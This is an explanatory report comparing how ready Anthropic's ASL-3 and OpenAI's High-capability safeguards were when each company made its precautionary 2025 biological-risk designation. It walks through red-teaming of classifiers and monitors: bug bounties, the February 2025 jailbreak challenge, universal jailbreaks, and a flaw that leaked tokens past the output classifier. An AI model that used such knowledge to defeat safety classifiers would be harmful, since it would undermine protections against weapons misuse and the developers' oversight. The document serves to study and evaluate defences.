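# Whether required safeguards were ready when AI developers made precautionary capability designations in 2025

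## What the safety frameworks required and when the warnings came

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names dangerous abilities in advance, tests its models for them, and commits to stronger protections once a model has them. Developers write these policies themselves and can amend them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, which includes an early-warning alert for models that approach a dangerous level of ability.

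In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model for the first time under the stronger protections in their safety frameworks, out of concern about biological weapons. Neither company had established that its model was dangerous enough to need those protections, but both had said months earlier that a model that dangerous was near.

### How a threshold triggers safeguards

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, the relevant threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic compares what such a person could do with full access to the model, funding and up to a year against what they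 could do using the online resources of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, has a similar threshold, called High capability, at which a model gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Few people have the expertise to build such weapons, and the worry is that a model that supplied it could greatly increase the number who can.

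Developers cannot safely test whether a novice with a chatbot would succeed in building a weapon. They rely instead on stand-ins, such as virology questions, planning exercises and long sessions with experts, which can leave considerable uncertainty. When results are uncertain, Anthropic's policy requires the company to show that a model is far enough below the threshold. If it cannot, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that this could go on for a substantial period with models that are not demonstrably close to the threshold.

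Such a decision is a precautionary designation. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, but could no longer rule it out. It kept the option of removing them if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

OpenAI's framework has no such default. Its Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, reviews the test results and makes what the framework calls a holistic judgment. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the document describing the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" but would treat the launch as High anyway. The framework allowed this choice but did not require it. OpenAI reasoned that each recent model had improved only a little on the last, and that a series of small improvements can take a model past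 a threshold even if none of them looks decisive. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card again reports a lack of definitive evidence and a precautionary High designation for a later model, gpt-5-thinking.

A precautionary designation requires the same safeguards as one based on proof. Anthropic therefore had to apply its full set of protections to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had to apply its own full set to ChatGPT agent.

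### What the safeguards have to stop

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so someone seeking such help through the ordinary product needs a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that most of the risk lies in help with long processes that take many exchanges and often fail. The company therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain. It did not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

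The main technical defence is a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into harmful and harmless. A blocking classifier checks inputs and outputs in real time and stops the harmful ones. Anthropic calls its version a Constitutional Classifier. Slower monitors can examine conversations afterwards, too late to stop an answer but in time to help developers spot an attack or ban a user. Developers test these safeguards through red-teaming, in which people try to defeat them. Some also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting working jailbreaks.

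People can also get around the safeguards by stealing the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's classifiers, so even excellent classifiers protect only the copy the developer controls. Anthropic gave this as the reason for guarding the weights so closely in its announcement of the new protections.

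### Anthropic's ASL-3 Standard

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. Every Claude model before Opus 4 ran under the second level, ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse harmful requests and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves. The next level, ASL-3, has a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft of weights.

Under the Deployment Standard Anthropic must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". To show that it is, Anthropic has to meet seven criteria:

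1. Make a compelling case that it has mapped the threats and the routes by which an attacker could misuse the deployed system.
2. Build a series of defensive layers, each able to catch attempts that slip past the one before.
3. Show by red-teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to extract, consistently, information that adds greatly to their ability to cause catastrophe.
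4. Show that it will find and repair jailbreaks fast enough to keep them from meaningfully helping an attacker.
5. State in advance what evidence would show that the system is running within the accepted risk, and review its performance at reasonable intervals.
6. Set rules for giving trusted users a version with weaker safeguards, and show that other controls make up the difference.
7. Document how all relevant models meet the other criteria when they run in a partner company's environment.

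The red-teaming criterion comes closest to setting a pass mark, but a footnote leaves open how many hours the testers get, how much access they have and what counts as failure. The word "consistently" means that one leaked answer is not enough to fail. The criterion covers only "generally" accessible systems, so versions for vetted customers fall under the trusted-user criterion. Anthropic deliberately left the standard loose when it revised the policy in October 2024, replacing a list of specific measures with outcomes so that it could change its methods as it learned. Outsiders therefore cannot check the standard item by item. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judge whether the safeguards as a whole are robust.

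Anthropic had, however, posted safeguard plans in October 2024, four months before its warning. The plans, which it labelled non-binding, are still on its page of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026). They describe four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers on prompts and answers, slower monitoring in which a cheap model passes suspicious text to a stronger one, and a procedure for detecting jailbreaks and retraining the classifiers against them. The plans show that the company knew roughly what it wanted to build by the time of the warning, but not that it had built it.

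The Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy is more concrete here because Anthropic names the attackers. It commits to protecting against activist and criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees, and broad state programmes that don't single it out. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, arguing that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to what those attackers can already do. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

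Four criteria back this up. Anthropic has to:

- model the threats;
- align its controls with established security frameworks, from physical barriers to decoys for intruders;
- plan independent audits and tests by expert attackers;
- document how the standard holds on partners' systems.

It expected the effort to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its staff.

### OpenAI's standard for High capability

OpenAI changed its rule between the warning and the designation. The version in force in February 2025, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), required the company to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk, using the same tests with and without safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower. The company noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might count as a safeguard that lowered the rating.

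On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the score threshold in its Preparedness Framework with a judgment about safeguards. Under version 2, a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the post announcing the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. It is hard to say whether they were stronger, since the Beta framework set its bar at a score of medium. OpenAI called the old method of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model flawed. This criticism was reasonable, because a model that refuses every test question may still answer someone with a good jailbreak. But a failure to meet the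 required score would have been easier to see than a failure to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

In place of the score, OpenAI's staff now write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways in which the harm could come about in a given release, match each with safeguards, choose a method and a minimum level for measuring how well each safeguard works, and estimate the risk that remains. To argue that misuse is under control they can make three kinds of claim:

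- Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, even with jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: if the model does help, people and software will catch the user before the harm grows too large.
- Trust-based access: the people with access will not misuse it.

An appendix suggests ways to check such claims, including measuring how long it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak, and a monitor's recall (the share of harmful cases it catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). OpenAI says these are illustrations, not a definitive list of what it will do for a given launch.

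The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague", arguing that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right demand at any level of capability. That is a fair criticism of the standard's central sentence. The appendix is less vague because it covers measures such as patching time and recall, and a developer that commits to a figure for these can miss it. But the framework sets no such figures, so readers have to look for them in each model's system card, after the company has decided to release the model.

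The security controls for High capability are firmer in one respect, because OpenAI says it will require them both while it develops a model and when it deploys one. They include up-to-date threat models, several overlapping barriers, strictly limited access with multi-factor authentication, checks on software suppliers, security staff on call around the clock, and regular outside audits. OpenAI refers to external and internal adversaries but doesn't say which of them the controls should defeat, and the LessWrong post argues that nobody can judge a level of security from principles of this kind. It would be easier to show that Anthropic had failed to meet its standard, because the theft of Claude Opus 4's weights by an ordinary criminal gang would be enough.

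### If the safeguards are not ready

Anthropic's policy sets out a sequence of fallbacks if a model needs ASL-3 protections that the company cannot put in place at once. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may first approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance. Anthropic's examples include blocking the model's responses, handing questions in the dangerous field to a weaker model, making the monitors more sensitive, and keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that fails, the company must replace the model with one below the threshold or, where the gap is in security, delete the weights. It must also pause the training of any model of equal or greater capability until the Security Standard is in place, though a gap in the Deployment Standard alone does not stop training.

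Anthropic expected that the harsher steps would rarely be necessary, and the examples show why. A company whose classifiers can't reliably separate dangerous biology from harmless biology can refuse far more biology requests. Some customers would complain, but the release could go ahead. Under this policy, unready safeguards would therefore be more likely to lead to an overcautious product, or a generous reading of "the same level of assurance", than to a delay.

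Version 2 of OpenAI's framework sets a standard for safeguards but no comparable sequence of steps to follow if they fall short. If the Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards insufficient, it can ask for more evidence or recommend further safeguards or different release conditions. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The company's leadership makes the decision and may do so without the group, but the board can reverse it. OpenAI is required to halt development of a model only at the Critical level, which is one above High.

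Both companies' frameworks also allow them to lower their requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

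### The warnings and the designations

The warning period is the time between a developer's public statement that a threshold was near and its first designation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 24 February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 February 2025, with deep research |
| Framework in force at the warning | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.0 | Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
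| Designation | 22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent |
| Framework in force at the designation | Version 2.2 | Version 2 |
| Warning period | 87 days | 142 days |

Anthropic gave its warning in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (Wu, 2025), a note dated 24 February, records both the release and the card. Anthropic kept the model under ASL-2 but saw "a substantial probability" that the next one might require ASL-3 safeguards. It said it had already made significant progress towards readiness and cited its research on Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic later explained that, after the launch, it decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had proved they were necessary. It wanted to have them in place before they were required and to start finding their faults early.

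OpenAI's warning came a day after Anthropic's, in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a tool for multi-step internet research. The company judged its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats and expected them to reach that capability "in the near future". It said it was increasing its investment in safeguards but did not say how far along they were.

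OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini before it made a designation. Their *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under version 2 of the framework, puts both models below High. Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* that in June the company repeated its forecast for upcoming models. ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, then became the first OpenAI product classified as High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025).

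The day counts run from publication, and both companies must have seen their test results somewhat earlier, so they had at least 87 and 142 days of warning. The February statement also mattered under OpenAI's own rules. Its 2023 framework required the company to harden security if a model reached high risk or was forecast to, and to finish the work by the time a model got there. OpenAI had noted that such measures "require adequate lead time". Version 2 has a looser requirement that work on safeguards begin once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. Anthropic's policy tied the ASL-3 requirements to the decision about a particular model, so the company's early start was voluntary.

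### Four questions of readiness

Whether a safeguard was ready depends on four questions, the first of which is whether it was in place on release day. Both frameworks required safeguards before deployment, so a published method or a promising prototype does not count. Jailbreak repair is harder to judge, because on release day a developer can have only the staff, tools and procedure in place, and the speed of repairs can be seen only later.

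A safeguard can be in place and still miss some of the requests that reach a model and the answers it gives. People use the same model through a chat application, a programming interface and cloud companies that resell it, and a classifier that covers only some of these routes leaves the others unprotected. Anthropic's criteria on partner environments and trusted users address this directly. OpenAI set out to address "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm.

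The released safeguard may also differ from the one that was tested, because developers keep changing both models and classifiers until shortly before launch. A good red-teaming result for an earlier classifier, or for the same classifier on a weaker model, is evidence about the version about to be released only to the extent that the two systems are alike.

The last question is whether the safeguard met the standard as written when the warning came. A company that has announced a deadline can meet it by improving the safeguard or by editing the standard, and can claim compliance either way. An edit may be legitimate, since some rules turn out to be badly made. The comparison is simple for Anthropic's Deployment Standard, because the company's change log records no changes to the seven criteria between October 2024 and the release of Claude Opus 4. The Security Standard did change in that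 period, but Anthropic did not completely rewrite the policy until February 2026. OpenAI's case is the hardest to assess. It replaced the deployment rule and narrowed the threshold, which in the Beta version had included helping experts develop any novel threat. The old test cannot be applied to ChatGPT agent as written, because it requires a score of medium, a level OpenAI abolished in April 2025.

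## Anthropic's blocking classifiers from research prototype to Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, Anthropic warned that its next model might need ASL-3 protections. It had already been working on the most important of these, its blocking classifiers, for at least six months. Invited testers had spent two months attacking a prototype, and the public had spent a week attacking a later version. After the warning, Anthropic decided to use the classifiers on its next model.

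### How a Constitutional Classifier is made

Refusal training gives weak protection on its own. Anthropic tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no other defence, and 86% worked, according to its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The post introduced a method that leaves the model unchanged and adds two others, one to check users' messages and one to check the main model's replies.

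Developers begin by listing what users may and may not get, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the research paper behind the post. Anthropic calls this list a constitution. The paper's constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or producing restricted chemicals but allows high-school chemistry and explanations of household products. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses into three groups: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be legitimate but also relate to the threats that concern it.

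Anthropic next turns the list into training examples. A version of Claude trained to answer everything, including dangerous requests, writes questions for each category and answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software then multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds harmless questions and answers from contractors so that the classifiers also learn what ordinary use looks like. The developers don't have to collect real attacks by hand, and they can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating a new set.

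The classifiers' robustness improved by over 40% when Sharma and colleagues included examples of permitted content generated from the harmless half of the constitution. A classifier that has learned to recognize harmless chemistry can be stricter with everything else.

The developers then fine-tune a language model on the examples, continuing its training on this one task. The input classifier labels the user's prompt. The output classifier's task is harder because chatbots show their answers as they write them, so a check at the end would come after the user had read everything. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it to predict, from each unfinished answer, whether the complete answer would be harmful. The training penalty adds up the errors in this prediction after every token (a word or part of a word). As training goes on, the score at each point gradually becomes the highest score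 so far, because in real use the system cannot take back a decision to stop.

Under this arrangement, an answer could still include harmful information before the classifier stops it. In a test of 10,000 attacks, Sharma and colleagues cut off the blocked answers at the point where the classifier would have stepped in, and found that 117 of them already contained harmful information.

Finally, the developer has to set the threshold, the score at which the system blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, such as homework questions. A measure of how well a classifier resists attack therefore means little without the rate at which it refuses harmless traffic, as the first large test of Anthropic's classifiers shows.

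### The prototype and the January 2025 paper

The work was public by 8 August 2024, 200 days before the warning. Anthropic was then preparing to pay outsiders to find flaws in its safeguards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company described a "next-generation" system that it had developed but not yet deployed, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

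In its non-binding plan of October 2024, Anthropic wrote that its teams were "currently developing and building" the deployment safeguards. The classifiers would score answers token by token, and the company would update them regularly with findings from monitoring, bug bounties and red-teaming. The company released much the same design seven months later. It also listed problems it still had to work on, including how to balance security with usefulness, resist attacks, and keep the safeguards consistent across platforms.

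For the bug bounty, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The testers received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a description of the system they were attacking. An automatic grader passed each extracted answer that contained at least half as much detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Testers could usually try once more after hearing which answers had passed.

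No tester got passing answers to all ten questions. The testers submitted 113 reports, nine of which had passing answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best tester reached six across all their reports combined. The paper's headline figure of over 3,000 hours of red-teaming is conservative. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate from usage logs is 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), though they note that the hours testers reported, which they used to calibrate the estimate, may have been too high.

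This is a strong result, but the prototype refused too much to be sold as a product. It rejected about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat application. The researchers had prioritized robustness and acknowledge that this refusal rate was impractical. A classifier that refuses nearly half of all harmless conversations will also block many attacks, so the bounty could not show how well a usable version would resist them.

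The bounty also revealed a fault in the software around the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that the system was still sending users up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm.

Sharma and colleagues used a simple calculation to connect these results to weapons. They assumed a project with many steps, where a novice with an unguarded model succeeds at each step 95% of the time. A novice facing the classifiers gets full detail for 60% of steps, as the best tester did, and half the detail for the other 40%, where the chance of success falls to 50%. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%. The difference compounds over 50 steps, and the researchers estimate that it reduces the chance of finishing by about five orders of magnitude. They rightly call the model illustrative, because it treats every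 step as independent and gives the novice only one try at each, whereas someone stuck on a real step could ask again or look elsewhere. The calculation explains why partial protection might be worth having against long projects, but not how much it is worth.

The second half of the paper addresses the refusals. The researchers built new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller and cheaper than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for the prototype. They used a longer list of permitted uses and more training data, and aimed the classifiers only at chemical weapons.

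| | Without classifiers | With the improved classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written jailbreaks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Added refusals on Claude.ai traffic | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The refusal figure comes from 5,000 sampled conversations, too few for the increase to be statistically significant. The classifiers would have affected chemists more than most users. The system blocked 3.4% of real users' harmless chemistry questions, in addition to those the model had already refused. It wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very hard science benchmark, and 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests the small ones were not capable enough at advanced chemistry to distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones.

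The low refusal rate was also partly due to the narrow subject. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, which covered more than chemical weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. That is far below 44%, but still more than four times the figure Anthropic publicised. The usable system had therefore faced only automated attacks, since the strong human test was of an unusable one.

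### The public challenge

Anthropic filled part of this gap from 3 to 10 February 2025 by letting anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the new classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons in sequence. After two days, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

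No one passed every question in the contest's first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least the first question, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. It judged that only one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to feed the model parts of an answer to pass the final question. The other two passed every question but had no single method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

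Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4, estimates that the challenge's four winners each needed at least 33 hours to break the system, and 50 on average. After passing seven questions, they needed at least three more hours of active work to pass the eighth. The contest lasted a week, which limited how many hours anyone could put in, so a longer one would probably have produced more winners.

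Conditions in the challenge favoured the attackers in two ways. An automatic grader told them almost immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone following dangerous instructions for real would have to try them out. Anthropic also did not update the classifiers during the week, though it planned to retrain them against new attacks in a live product. But the 50 hours covers only the time spent finding a jailbreak. If a skilled person posts one online, a novice can use it without doing that work, and the protection then depends on how soon the company notices.

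Anthropic also argued that the jailbreaks damaged the answers. It scored answers by counting specific details that unguarded models tend to give, and wrote that the unguarded scores were "consistently much higher" than those from the jailbreaks. The second question was an exception, with jailbroken answers averaging 4.8 points in Anthropic's table and unguarded ones 4.4. Over all eight questions, the jailbroken answers earned about 69% as many points as the unguarded ones. Anthropic says a large part of this difference is probably due to participants having a reason to stop early, since they could move on once they had a passing score. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how good the answers could have been if participants had kept going.

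### From the warning to the release

The challenge ended two weeks before Anthropic gave its warning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In its 3 February post, the company had already said it hoped the classifiers would let it release models that had passed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the paper predicted that they would play a crucial part in meeting ASL-3.

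Anthropic had 87 days between the warning and the release of Claude Opus 4, and 287 days between the August announcement and the release. A company starting from nothing at the warning would have had less than a third of the time Anthropic had, even without counting any work Anthropic did before August. Anthropic still had considerable work to do, because the classifiers from the challenge covered the wrong kind of weapon for the launch, and they were larger and refused more harmless requests than Anthropic wanted in a product.

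Before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran another invitation-only bounty programme to test a new, unreleased version of its classifiers. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a reward of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The first participants came from the previous year's programme, so they already knew this kind of defence. They attacked the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Claude Opus 4 was not yet out. The programme ended on 18 May, four days before the release.

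Anthropic published less about this bounty than about the two earlier tests, although the system it tested was much closer to the final product. Anthropic reported that the bounty and other red-teaming had found several ways to extract information of concern, that this information was badly degraded "in most cases", and that it had identified effective remedies for all the weaknesses. It did not give the number of participants, hours or successful reports for the bounty, so no figure can be compared with the 50 hours of the February challenge.

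It did publish figures from automated tests of the release candidate, the version about to go live.

| Test of the release candidate | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% (older system: 93.1%) |
| Known attack types applied to 25 biology questions | 99.7% |
| Material from an internal trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| WMDP, a public question set | 64.6% |
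| Virology Capabilities Test, a public question set | 72.3% |

The comparison with the older system is the most encouraging, because that system had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. The share of attacks that got past fell from 6.9% to 1.7%. But those attacks were written to beat an early version of the classifiers, and nobody had adapted them to the release candidate. New classifiers will often do well against attacks written for old ones. The result shows that the release candidate was no worse at blocking attacks Anthropic knew about, which was worth checking because Anthropic had made the classifiers smaller.

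The 99.7% comes from about 10,000 prompts, so around 30 got through. If most of those came from one type of attack, that type might work on many questions and come close to a universal jailbreak, whereas failures scattered over many types would be harder to exploit. Sharma and colleagues had checked this for their chemical classifiers and found that no single type of attack got answers to all ten questions. Anthropic's report doesn't break down the release candidate's failures by type of attack.

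The two lowest scores, on WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, are less bad than they look. WMDP uses questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but omit the most dangerous parts, and the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out some clearly hazardous material. Anthropic did not expect to block everything in either. A good classifier may need to let many of the questions through, in which case a score of 100% would suggest that it blocked too much virology. The scores show that the classifiers reacted to a wide range of biology, but they don't measure recall, because nobody has said which questions should have been blocked. Anthropic's internal trial, in which the classifiers scored 100%, is closer to the real concern.

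Anthropic also tested whether a working jailbreak would help a novice. It recruited 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group of eight had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that ran an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both.

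This test comes closer than any of the others to measuring whether people can get dangerous help, which is the question in the safety framework. But with only eight people in a group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. The group also had technical trouble, which Anthropic tried to make up for with an extra day. The test covered only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would degrade the answers as much.

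### How closely the tests matched the product

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had evidence from several systems, but none was quite the same as the one in the product.

| Test | Classifiers | Model behind them | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bug bounty | Prototype that refused 44% of traffic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
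| Public challenge, February 2025 | Larger than the production ones | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chemical weapons |
| Second bug bounty, to 18 May 2025 | Updated, not yet released | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Questions based on Anthropic's threat model |
| Automated attacks on 25 questions | Release candidate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | Biology |
| Release, 22 May 2025 | Production version | Claude Opus 4 | Biological weapons |

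The subject is the most obvious mismatch. A footnote in Anthropic's launch report says that the classifiers would at first focus "exclusively on biological weapons", and that the company was considering extending them to other types. The capability threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The February questions were about a subject that the new classifiers were not trained to block, so someone who put one to Claude Opus 4 on release day would have faced mainly the older defences. The public challenge showed that Anthropic's method could produce a classifier that was hard to break, but it could not show that the biological version was equally hard to break, because results varied widely even between questions in a single test. In the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues found that only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while over 30 did on the easiest.

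Anthropic itself wrote of the February results that there was "no guarantee that the deployed system achieves the same level of robustness". The company explained that the production classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, so the released system might be less robust than the challenge results suggested. It added that the answers a real attacker needed might be easier to extract than those in the test. It also expected attackers to improve with practice, since few had faced classifiers like these before.

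Both changes would probably weaken the classifiers if all else stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues had found that robustness rose steadily with classifier size, and a lower target for false positives usually means a higher threshold for blocking, which lets more attacks through. Better training data can make up for some of this, and the automated comparison suggests that it did for attacks Anthropic already had on file. Only people trying new attacks could show whether it also did for attacks not on file, so the missing figures from the May bounty are the biggest gap in the published evidence.

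The difference between the models probably matters less. A more capable model might follow a complicated jailbreak that an older one would fail to follow, so a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could overstate how well the classifiers work. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later Anthropic paper, that the result depends far more on the strength of the classifiers than on the model behind them.

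Their paper also has figures that may help fill the gap, from a "last-generation" system that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used an input classifier built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model to check outputs. Red-teamers sent it about 695,000 queries and found 13 serious weaknesses, defined as attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Four of the attacks got answers to all eight, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. In its first week on production traffic, the system refused 0.073% of requests, about a fifth of the rate in the January 2025 paper.

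Cunningham and colleagues do not say when the red-teaming took place or whether the system they tested was the one that guarded Claude Opus 4 at launch. It resembles the system in the May bounty, which also ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the two were the same or nearly so, Anthropic's caution was justified, because the classifiers had become far less of a nuisance to ordinary users but skilled attackers needed roughly half as long to break them as in February. The comparison is loose, because the questions and the attackers differed and the 27 hours are the attackers' own estimates.

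Anthropic wrote that its first implementation of ASL-3 would "almost certainly not be perfect". It described the compute overhead of the launch classifiers as "moderate", without giving a percentage. On the day it released Claude Opus 4, the company moved the bounty's participants to the new model, where they could attack it and the classifiers together.

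## OpenAI's refusal training and monitors for ChatGPT agent

When OpenAI and Anthropic gave their warnings in February 2025, OpenAI had much less safeguard work to show publicly. The monitor central to its later safeguards appeared with o3 in April, 50 days after OpenAI's warning. OpenAI kept developing the monitor and the safeguards around it until it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July.

### The layers in order

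OpenAI designed its safeguards around a threat model, a description of how someone might use the product to cause severe harm, which it refined with outside experts in biosecurity and virology. It covers the stages of acquiring or modifying a known respiratory virus. OpenAI focused most on steps that an attacker cannot skip, that many kinds of attackers share, and where AI would help a great deal. It concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning ChatGPT agent for weeks or months. Much of the design depends on this estimate, because if it is right, the safeguards can let through an occasional harmful answer as long as they stop most of them and someone notices who is asking.

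OpenAI then sorted biological content into three categories. Weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covers meaningful help with designing, modifying, growing, stabilizing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, though a vaccine researcher might also need such help. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that would not directly equip anyone for laboratory work.

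These categories underlie four layers of protection:

1. **Refusal training.** OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for weaponization help and to keep its answers on dual-use topics general, without steps that someone could follow.
2. **A fast classifier.** A small, quick model decides whether a piece of text is about biology. If it is, the text goes on to the next check.
3. **A reasoning monitor.** A slower model, which works through a problem before answering, decides which category the content belongs to and so whether the user may see it.
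4. **Account bans.** Software scans conversations for signs of misuse, and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, can ban the user. OpenAI also tries to catch banned people who return under other accounts, and may tell the police in extreme cases.

The classifier and the monitor together serve the same purpose as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They check the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Splitting the work presumably saves money, because running a reasoning model on every request, including routine ones, would be expensive. But if the fast classifier fails to recognize content as biology, the monitor never checks it.

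OpenAI also acknowledged that users could sometimes briefly see forbidden information, in a summary of the model's reasoning or in the display of its actions, before the system blocked the final answer. The company thought what they saw was unlikely to contain enough detail to be dangerous. Anthropic had a similar problem and counted how often harmful text appeared before its classifier stopped the output, but OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happened.

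### From o3 to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Both were below its High threshold, so the framework did not yet require these safeguards. OpenAI still gave both models a reasoning monitor, adapted from one it used for image generation in GPT-4o. To test the monitor, red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours on biological risk and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI then ran its blocking rules over those conversations and found that the monitor would have missed four, a recall of 98.7%.

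That figure is weak evidence of how well the monitor would stop a determined attacker. OpenAI applied the monitor to the red-teamers' conversations afterwards, so they had not been trying to get past it. OpenAI said that the test did not simulate people who try another approach after a request is blocked. The company relied on human monitoring to deal with them.

Running the monitor on o3 was probably the most useful thing OpenAI did with its warning period, because it gave the company three months of experience with real users before its own rules required such safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) says this experience led to large improvements in the technical systems and let OpenAI work out "the kinks" in human review. By then, initial versions of the whole plan were running on o3 and many other models.

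OpenAI repeated the warning in its June post, with 29 days to go, and listed the planned layers. It said they were difficult to test because most expert red-teamers don't know enough biology to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and most biologists have little practice at breaking models. OpenAI was using both groups and pairing them for the most sophisticated attacks. One item on the list was clearly unfinished, as the company was still developing the rules under which vetted institutions could use a less restricted model.

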